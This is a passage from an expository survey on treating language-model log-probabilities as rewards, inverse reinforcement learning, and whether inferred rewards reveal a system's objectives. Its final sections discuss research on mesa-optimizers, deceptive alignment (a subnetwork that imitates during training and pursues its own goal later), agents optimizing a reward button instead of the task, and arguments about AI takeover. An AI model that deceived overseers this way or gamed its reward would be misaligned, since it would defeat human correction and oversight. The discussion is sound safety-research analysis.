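| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so programming was outside its training. Over three models and four tests, sharpening whole sequences beat low temperature in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sharpening generated nearly nine times as much text per answer. On the mathematics test, a power of 4 worked better than higher or lower powers. Karan and Du had expected this because a more probable answer isn't necessarily more correct.

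Sharpening helps when the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes this situation and trains a model to produce sharpened answers directly, without repeated revision. If b is the right answer in the example and the endings after a are three different wrong answers, ordinary sampling is wrong 60% of the time and greedy choice is always wrong, while the most probable sequence is right.

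If the three endings after a are instead different routes to the same right answer, sharpening can make a majority vote choose wrongly. The right answer has 60% of the probability, so a vote over many ordinary samples would choose it. Squaring the probabilities reduces its share to 43%, and it loses the vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening with a power of 4 reduced the accuracy of such votes in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one representative case, the total probability of correct solutions tended to rise, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

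Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how well probability predicts correctness across eight ways of generating text and six tests. Within most tests, a model was right more often on the questions where its answers were more probable. But choosing between actions or sequences means comparing answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the relationship was often weak or absent. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable text didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

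## Language-model log-probabilities read as rewards or values

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and several papers have read these probabilities as rewards or action values. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only to copy written demonstrations also learns a reward for every word it might write. If so, developers could then train the model on that reward without asking anyone to judge its answers.

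### Writing as a decision problem

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has about 128,000 tokens to choose from (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The dynamics are deterministic because they only add the chosen token to the text. A run ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. The discount factor is usually 1.

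The model adds one token at a time and can reach a given text in only one way, so the possible texts form a tree and no state occurs twice in a run. The dynamics are more complicated in a conversation, because the user's replies also change the state and nobody knows the rule that produces them.

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and training then raises the probability of each token in those responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes pre-training in the same way, with ordinary documents as the demonstrations. The "expert" is then everyone who wrote those documents, including people who made factual errors.

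Suppose a user asks a fine-tuned model for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" with probability 0.55, "Sydney" with 0.25 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.20. Each word is one token, and the first word determines the rest of the response.

### The argument that fine-tuning learns a reward

Li, Vu and colleagues begin with IQ-Learn, which looks for the action values that give the expert the largest lead over the best competing policy. With no discount and no penalty on the reward, it maximises the average of this quantity over the demonstrations:

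Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

The sum is the implied reward that the expert collects. V(s₀) is the most that any policy can collect under that reward, counting the entropy bonus. Together, the two parts subtract the value of every state in the run once, as long as the value after the end is 0. We can therefore pair each value with the action taken in the same state:

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

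The right-hand side is the log-probability of the expert's response, which fine-tuning maximises. The algebra is correct, but this special case leaves out IQ-Learn's penalty, which selects one reward among those that fit. Without the penalty, all action values that produce the same probabilities do equally well.

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token, then converts the logits to probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit), just as a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q) at temperature 1. The logits can therefore serve as soft action values. But adding the same number to every logit in a state can change the implied rewards without changing the probabilities, so fine-tuning doesn't determine those rewards.

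*From r to Q* (2024) had already connected language models trained on human preferences with action values. Working backwards from the end of the text, it proves that in the token problem each reward function has exactly one optimal action-value function, and vice versa. As with classifier scores, even random numbers, read as action values, have a matching reward function. Unlike demonstrations, the preferences show which of two responses someone considered better.

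*Q-SFT* (2024), which deals with multi-turn tasks such as dialogue, treats values as something a model has to learn separately. It calls value learning "very different from traditional next-token prediction" and notes that the usual way of learning values requires changing the model, for example by adding new outputs with weights learned from scratch.

Li, Vu and colleagues then conclude that the log-probability is a shaped reward:

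log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This holds by definition if r is the reward implied by the logits. They call r the task reward, which is correct only if the writers of the demonstrations chose responses with probability proportional to exp(total reward) and the model learned those probabilities exactly.

Even if both conditions hold, demonstrations don't show which tokens received the reward. In a tree of texts, shaping can move reward from one token of a response to another without changing the total. In the example, the log-probability gives −1.61 to "The" and 0 to each later word, including "Canberra", the word that makes the answer correct. A reward of −1.61 given only at the end of this response would explain the same demonstrations, so the log-probability is one of many ways to divide the total among the tokens.

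*Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy's visits. The proof needs a penalty that grows at least as fast as a square, although the equivalence with fine-tuning needed no penalty. It also assumes that the learner's visits match the expert's exactly at the solution. If they did, the best reward under such a penalty would be the one with the smallest penalty, such as 0 everywhere, whoever the expert was. The proof therefore gives little support to rewards taken from a fine-tuned model.

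### The "endogenous reward"

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a broader claim. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, and they call its output the endogenous reward. It is the implied reward computed from the logits. Over a whole response, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

total reward = α log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

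Here α is the temperature. V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so ranking those responses by this total means ranking them by probability. Li, Xu and colleagues say that responses frequent in the training data get a higher reward.

They also accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward. Instead, they ask how well the endogenous reward predicts which of two responses is better. Assuming soft-optimal writers, they prove that the predicted probability of preferring one response is off by at most

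αHε / 2

where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any log-probability. With α = 1 and 100 tokens, an ε of 0.02 already gives a bound of 1, which says nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. And ε is the largest error over every token in every state, including tokens that no writer used there.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. Accuracy was 64.6% when Qwen was asked whether each response was good and the probability of "yes" was used as the score.

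Scores varied widely by subject. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would score 50%. On the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, it scored 49.4%, while the "yes" method scored 57.8%.

These results don't test the total in the formula above, because Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token's weight was 0.93 times the previous token's, down to a minimum of 0.03 from the 50th token on. With these weights, the values of intermediate states no longer cancel, so the arbitrary offsets in the logits can affect the ranking. The weights also reduce the disadvantage of long responses. The test also doesn't isolate what a model learns from demonstrations, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been trained on preferences too.

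Li, Xu and colleagues changed the reward by changing the instruction in the prompt. The model picked the preferred academic response 76.9% of the time with an instruction for academic writing, but only 32.0% of the time with one for literature and art. The instruction specifies which kind of response is wanted, so the reward here contains new information.

### Training a model on its own log-probabilities

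If developers use the log-probability as the only reward in reinforcement learning, the response with the highest total reward is the one that was already most probable under the model. In the example, a perfectly trained agent would always answer "Canberra".

Adding the entropy bonus at the same temperature makes the training pointless. For any new policy,

average log-probability under the fine-tuned model + entropy of the new policy = −KL(new policy ∥ fine-tuned model)

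A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, so the best new policy is the fine-tuned model itself. A policy that always answers "Canberra" has an average log-probability of −0.60 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −0.60. The fine-tuned model has an average log-probability of −1.00 and an entropy of 1.00, for a total of 0.

Developers more often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

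P(response)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the whole-sequence sharpening described in the previous section. With β = 1, the three responses in the example get probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. With β = 0.01, the power is 101 and "Canberra" is practically certain.

Li, Xu and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee for reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Their upper bound on the trained policy's loss relative to the expert grows with H, while their bound for the fine-tuned model grows with H². The policy in the theorem maximises the reward without an entropy bonus, so it always gives the most probable response. If the writers were soft-optimal and the model had learned their probabilities exactly, that response would have the highest true reward. But a translation model whose most probable output is an empty sentence fails at least one of these conditions. The theorem also compares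 only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model's actual loss is larger.

Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a frozen copy supplying the reward and β set to 0.01. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. Sharpening is a plausible explanation, because Karan and Du got large gains from the same model without any training. Li, Xu and colleagues generated all test answers at a temperature of 0.6, so their comparison doesn't show whether the untrained model would have done as well at a lower temperature.

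They also explain that repeating the procedure gains nothing because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that produced it. Extracting a reward from the new policy and training again would give the same policy.

One model's log-probabilities can still be useful for training another. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest using a large model's endogenous reward to train a smaller one. With the matching entropy bonus, the smaller model would learn to reproduce the larger model's distribution. This could improve the smaller model a great deal, but it would pick up the larger model's habits as well as its knowledge.

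### Length, wording and common phrases

"Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are equally correct, but their log-probabilities are −0.60 and −1.61. This gap of 1.01 is larger than the gap of 0.79 between "Canberra" and the wrong answer, "Sydney", which scores 0.22 higher than the longer correct answer. Someone who reads these numbers as rewards would conclude that the writers cared more about brevity than about correctness.

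Longer responses also tend to score lower, as with the translation models in the previous section. A common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is exp(−average log-probability per token), as Zeng and colleagues explain.

Averaging creates a different bias, towards predictable padding. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average log-probability of −0.69. Adding ten tokens of stock phrases with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.35 without making the response more useful. The average is also not a sum of rewards, so the argument that the log-probability is a shaped reward doesn't apply to it.

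A reference policy, made up of the writer's default probabilities, could again separate habit from preference. The version that Zeng and colleagues describe makes

P(response) proportional to default(response) × exp(reward / β)

The log-probability is then the log of the default plus the reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. Subtracting the log of the default would leave the reward, up to that constant and the scale. Suppose the writers' defaults are 0.44 for "Canberra", 0.40 for "Sydney" and 0.16 for "The capital is Canberra". The relative score in the table is the log of the fine-tuned probability divided by the other probability:

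| Response | Fine-tuned model | Log-probability | Relative to the writers' defaults | Relative to a half-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Relative to the defaults, the two correct answers score the same and the wrong one scores lower. But this works only because the example supplies the right defaults, which demonstrations don't reveal. Zeng and colleagues also note that this model assumes we know every response the writer could have chosen, which is unrealistic for text.

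### Subtracting a half-trained checkpoint

Li, Vu and colleagues recognise that the plain log-probability favours short responses. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, in their case halfway through:

reward = log π(token | text), fully trained − log π(token | text), half-trained

This difference measures how much the second half of fine-tuning raised or lowered the token's log-probability. Li, Vu and colleagues interpret it as competence gained during training. A token that has the same probability under both models gets 0, so adding a word doesn't necessarily lower the total.

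The last column of the table uses a half-trained model with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. "Sydney" gets a negative reward because the model became less likely to say it. The longer correct answer gets the highest reward because its probability rose by a third, although it is still the least probable of the three responses. The two correct answers don't tie because the half-trained model differs from the writers' defaults.

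The shaping theorem alone doesn't justify subtracting the half-trained model's log-probability, which contains that model's own implied reward as well as a shaping term. The subtraction leaves the difference between two rewards, plus a shaping term, and the best response under that difference may not be the best under either reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues' bound on how much the checkpoint changes the returns seems to assume that both models share one task reward and differ only in their state values. If so, the two log-probabilities would differ only by shaping, and every response to a prompt would have the same total, which would leave reinforcement learning nothing to learn. The totals in the table differ, so the two models don't imply the same reward.

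The method can also be seen as extending the training that has already happened. With a KL penalty towards the fully trained model and a coefficient of 1, the best policy takes that model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the factor by which it changed in the second half of training, and then rescales. "Sydney", which fell from 0.35 to 0.25, would fall further to 0.17. This helps if the second half of training improved the model and more of the same change would improve it further. With a very small penalty, however, the best response is the one whose probability rose by the largest factor, even if it is still rare. A response that went from one in a million to one in a thousand would score higher than all three answers in the example.

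Li, Vu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00001, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy. Other limits on training, such as a small learning rate, presumably kept the policy from reaching that extreme.

They also guarantee that if training raises the total learned reward by m, the true return rises by at least m minus 2H times the largest error in the reward for any token. For a response of 100 tokens (H = 100) and an error of 0.1, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 20 before the guarantee implied any improvement. The best and worst totals in the table differ by about 0.6.

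### What happened when the checkpoint was left out

Li, Vu and colleagues tested the method on four pre-trained models. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a collection in which language models wrote much of the text, and then used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the new model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of instructions, with ties counting as half a win. A score above 50% therefore means that the extra training helped:

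| Model | Test | With checkpoint subtracted | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| | Arena-Hard | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| | LIMA | 62.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| | LIMA | 59.8% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| | Arena-Hard | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| | LIMA | 59.3% | 42.7% |
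| Gemma-3-4B | AlpacaEval | 66.7% | 50.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| | LIMA | 66.8% | 48.8% |

With the checkpoint, the new models won more than half of the comparisons on every test. On MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, they scored 0.22 to 0.46 points higher than the fine-tuned models. In nearly every comparison, the method also beat two other methods that use only demonstrations. These gains are fairly consistent, but a language model judged the responses, and its judgments may have been biased toward certain styles or lengths.

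With the log-probability alone, 11 of the 12 win rates were below 50%, and all four MT-Bench scores were below those of the fine-tuned models. So the quantity that is a shaped task reward according to the theory generally made the models worse. The improvement depended on the checkpoint, which the theory doesn't account for. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the failure to the bias towards short responses. They show that if the end marker is the most probable token, an agent trained on log-probabilities has an incentive to stop immediately.

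A checkpoint from about halfway through training worked best. An earlier one made the differences large and noisy, and a later one was so similar to the final model that little reward remained.

Li, Vu and colleagues also tried the implied reward, which adds the value of the current state to the log-probability and subtracts the value of the next state. As they write it, this reward includes no checkpoint and differs from the log-probability only by shaping, so both should have the same best responses. Yet training on the implied reward gave win rates between 51.8% and 63.5%, well above those for the log-probability alone. The difference probably arose during training, which stops long before reaching the best policy, rather than from how the two rewards rank complete responses.

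Giving the checkpoint-relative reward all at once at the end of a response usually worked less well than giving it token by token. For Mistral-7B, the single end-of-response reward produced win rates just below 50%. The total reward was again the same either way, so spreading it over the tokens seems to have made learning easier. In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked calculation of overtime pay, and the wrong digit received a low reward. A single example can't show how often the method finds such errors.

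### Adding a penalty during fine-tuning

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the part of IQ-Learn that the equivalence with fine-tuning omits. Their version minimises

λ × [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′)]² − log π(a | s)

averaged over the demonstrations. The expression in square brackets is the implied reward, up to a scale, and v is a learned state value. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ favours models whose implied rewards are small, so the log-probability of each token has to fit the values of the states before and after it.

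The penalty also changes the model's probabilities. When the text ends after a single choice, the penalty for the best v(s) is λ times the variance of the log-probabilities of the demonstrated tokens. That variance is 0 when the model assigns them all the same probability, so the penalty pushes the model towards variety among the responses that people wrote.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with GAIL, using T5 and PaLM 2 models. With T5, the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning slightly improved accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and summary quality on XSUM, a set of news articles. They improved variety more. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary fine-tuning could also increase variety, but a strong bonus sharply reduced performance.

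The penalised method needed only the demonstrations. GAIL also needed text generated by the model during training, had to start from a fine-tuned model, and was very hard to keep stable with PaLM 2. Wulfmeier and colleagues began to analyse the rewards extracted from the demonstrations, which they consider potentially useful for later training on preferences.

### Rewards that depend on the exact words

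Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested log-probabilities as judges of responses more directly. They compared two kinds of reward model, both trained on preferences. An implicit reward model scores a response by

β log [P(response | prompt), trained model ÷ P(response | prompt), reference model]

where the reference is usually the model before training. An explicit reward model instead computes one number from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same data and the same loss.

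In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the paraphrase that disagreed.

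Razin and colleagues' analysis of training suggests how this happens. Raising the probability of a word after some text lowers the probability of other words there, and it can have the same effect after texts with a similar meaning. A paraphrase of the preferred response uses those other words, so its score can fall. Conversely, paraphrases of a rejected response can gain. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% for words it hasn't seen in training. An explicit model can do better if its representations place similar meanings close together.

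With six language models and more realistic data, the results were mixed:

| Training data | What the test changed | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Nothing (new examples of the same kind) | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The wording or the language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | The subject, to mathematics or code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Nothing (new examples of the same kind) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
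| Mathematics | The wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | The subject, to chat or code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed. Removing the reference model from the score didn't close this gap, so the reference model was not its cause. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

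Fine-tuning on demonstrations converts logits to probabilities in the same way, so making one wording more likely can also make others less likely. But it has no rejected responses whose paraphrases could become more likely, so the 2% figure doesn't apply directly.

Another experiment shows that a relative score can contain information that a ranking by plain probability misses. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward model scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but it generated no correct routes. For the model to rank routes correctly, training only had to raise the probability of correct ones by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. If a correct route's probability rises from one in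 a billion to one in a million, its relative score is high, but the model will still almost never generate it.

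## What a learned score shows about a system's objective

A model can rank correct routes above wrong ones without ever generating a correct one. Whether it has "learned the objective" of finding routes depends on what that phrase means. People use it for at least four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Fit: the system's recorded behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, under the function. | The recordings are enough. |
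| Prediction: the function predicts what the system will do in new conditions. | Someone has to observe the system in conditions that played no part in fitting the function. |
| Mechanism: the system computes the function internally, and the result drives its choices. | Someone has to find the quantity inside the system, change it, and check that the choices change accordingly. |
| Intention: the function is what the demonstrator wanted. | This takes knowledge of the demonstrator, including how their wants lead to actions. |

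A function can pass one of these tests for the learner but fail it for the expert. In the worked problem, the reward implied by the large-margin classifier fits both the optimal expert and a learner that copies the expert. If the problem is changed so that waiting ends the run, this reward predicts that both will keep waiting, which is correct only for the learner.

### From "acts as if" to "pursues"

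People often infer a system's mechanism from how well a score fits its behaviour. They reason that the system acts as if it were maximising the score, that the score is the optimal action value for some reward, and that the system therefore pursues that reward.

The opening step is literally true of a greedy learner but less true of a language model that samples its words, because sampling often picks a word that isn't the most probable.

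The next step is true but uninformative, because any set of numbers is optimal for some reward, including the rolls of a die.

The conclusion can be wrong even when the implied reward is exactly right. Suppose a learner has stored the true optimal action values, so its implied reward is the true reward. If the environment then changes so that waiting ends the run, the learner still waits and earns 0, no matter how many times it runs. A system that pursued the true reward would take instead of waiting, at least after a few runs had ended badly.

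On the first run, however, a system that pursued the reward but still expected waiting to lead to B would also wait. Repeated failure counts against the reward only if we assume that a system pursuing a reward learns from its mistakes. Behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, which is about how the system gets from a reward to an action.

### Separating a reward from a decision procedure

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

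They prove that, for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The table gives five explanations of the expert who waits and collects, with rewards listed in the order wait, take, collect, leave.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
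| Looks ahead and maximises the return | 0, 1, 2, 0 | Wait, collect |
| Looks ahead and minimises the return | 0, −1, −2, 0 | Wait, leave |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Wait, collect |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, −1, 0 | Take |
| Ignores the reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Anything |

All five explanations fit the expert perfectly. The reward for the planner that picks the highest immediate reward is identical to the large-margin classifier's scores. A machine that maximised the negative reward would wait and then leave, which earns a true reward of 0, the worst possible result.

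Observing the expert in other environments doesn't show whether it maximises the true reward or minimises its negative. If waiting ends the run, the maximiser chooses to take because 1 is more than 0, and the minimiser does the same because −1 is less than 0. The two make the same choices under any dynamics and any discount. Comparing two environments could identify the reward in an earlier section only because the calculation assumed a soft-optimal expert.

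The two explanations differ only in notation if the goal is to predict the expert. Control engineers routinely minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. But the sign matters once someone gives the inferred numbers to a machine that maximises them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, contrasts preferences with theories in physics. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, but two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions from someone who wants to help.

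### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

If an explanation fits, applying its planner to its reward gives the policy. That step takes very little code, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation whose planner ignores the reward needs only that program and a reward of 0, so its length is close to the minimum. Changing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no code. A preference for short programs therefore gives no strong reason to reject the explanation in which the expert minimises the negated reward.

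Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest one. It would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also differ on what counts as irrational, and how people judge their own values can change with the order of the questions.

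These considerations support the conjecture only weakly. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest description will be long. If people have something like goals and a planning process, a program that models both may be the shortest way to reproduce what they do. The complexity of human planning doesn't show that a shorter program exists. But the problem of sign doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest, its negative would be about as short.

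### Assumptions about the demonstrator

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing between such explanations requires assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people already share such assumptions.

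*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways of adding the missing information. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but this alone doesn't determine the sign of the reward. One also assumes that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the minimiser. The other also uses some tasks where the observer already knows the person's reward.

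Known rewards can help show whether an expert is minimising their reward. Suppose we know that the expert wants money, and we offer 2 for pressing a red button and 0 for pressing a blue one. If they press red, they are not minimising their reward, and if they plan the same way in the worked problem, they aren't minimising it there either.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a reward and produced a policy. They trained it on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce each person's behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting losses were far larger than the gains from learning the bias, even when some rewards were known.

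Assuming near-optimality can also lead to wrong inferences, because people make systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that allows only random mistakes can't show whether the student underestimated the work. A model that instead treats the student as overvaluing short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

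A bias can make behaviour more informative, but only if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the choice doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimistic person risks the hole to go for the larger reward, so the direction shows which one it is.

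### Objectives inside the learner

It is natural to assume that a human expert was trying to do the task well, but assuming the same of a trained network needs its own support. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A network trained by behaviour cloning may only react to its input, or it may search for actions that do well by some objective. The paper calls a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

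"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from what the system does. By this definition even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so we can't infer anything about a system's mechanism from its behavioural objective. The behavioural objective also isn't unique unless we choose a planner, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

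For a greedy learner, the learned score passes the test of mechanism because the software computes the scores, and changing one can change which action it chooses. The implied reward doesn't pass, because the learner never needs to compute it to choose an action.

Examining a system's internal workings can sometimes reveal what its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she will win or lose a large sum. She may be calling because she wants the money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

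Suppose Alice is a program with two possible versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below 0.5. Both call in this hand, but researchers can tell which version is playing by reading the code, provided the variables represent what their names suggest. A neural network's internal quantities have no such names, so researchers would have to establish what each one represents before using it in the same way.

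### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even in reinforcement learning, which does have a reward, it is generally a mistake to expect the trained system to pursue it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. This definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the agent to represent the reward internally.

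Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely after they lead to reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it, and pressing it wouldn't get more rubbish into the bin.

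Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that mainly pursue it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue that. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require the agent to explore far more than a real one could.

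One commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers, but points out that designers typically use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. Others have replied that this view of training was already familiar and changes less than Turner suggests. A reward can strongly shape an agent's motives without becoming one of them, and improving the reward is still one of the most powerful tools a designer has.

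Turner also accepts that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and that an agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward would be a reward optimizer. The essay gives reasoning and examples but no experiments. One could test which description fits a given system by offering it a choice between getting the reward and doing the task.

There is even less reason to think that a learner trained by behaviour cloning pursues the implied reward, because training never computes a reward that could strengthen anything. Methods such as IQ-Learn compute a reward, but they use it to fit the scores, and the finished policy can act without it.

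### Whether a good imitator inherits human limits

An imitator that doesn't pursue a reward of its own may be safer than a system that does. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be imitating people very poorly, even though it was trained to imitate them well.

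They answer six arguments to the contrary, which they reconstruct from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and colleagues:

| Argument | Why imitation might be dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction requires a part that decides what to think about, and that part could seek power in order to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected the current computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world. |
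| Cartesian demon | The imitator may suspect that distant intelligent beings produced its data and will insert harmful errors. | A similar explanation without those beings is simpler. |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Do this optimally" is simpler to learn than "do this as a person would". | People never act optimally in that extreme sense, so the data contradict the simpler rule. |
| Character destiny | A model that writes a story about a superintelligence may act it out. | The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world. |
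| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which could pursue its own ends. | The planner only works out what a person would plan, and nothing carries out any other plan it computes. |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goal could imitate well during training and pursue the goal afterwards. | Training gives that part no reason to consider later events, and would tend to replace it. |

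The answer to the rational-subroutine argument is that an imitator can contain a planner without being driven by it. A planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. To predict how a person would order computer parts, the imitator might give the planner the person's goal and a keyboard. The planner would then produce a list of keystrokes stored in memory, but the parts would not be ordered unless something pressed the keys.

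Cohen and Hutter discuss deceptive alignment by supposing that a network has one part that imitates people and another that controls whether the imitation is output. During training, the controlling part always has to let the imitation through. A constant could do that equally well, so training should tend to reuse that part's parameters for something more helpful. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive because it depends on how the network is built. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues developed the original argument about deceptive alignment in the context of reinforcement learning, not imitation.

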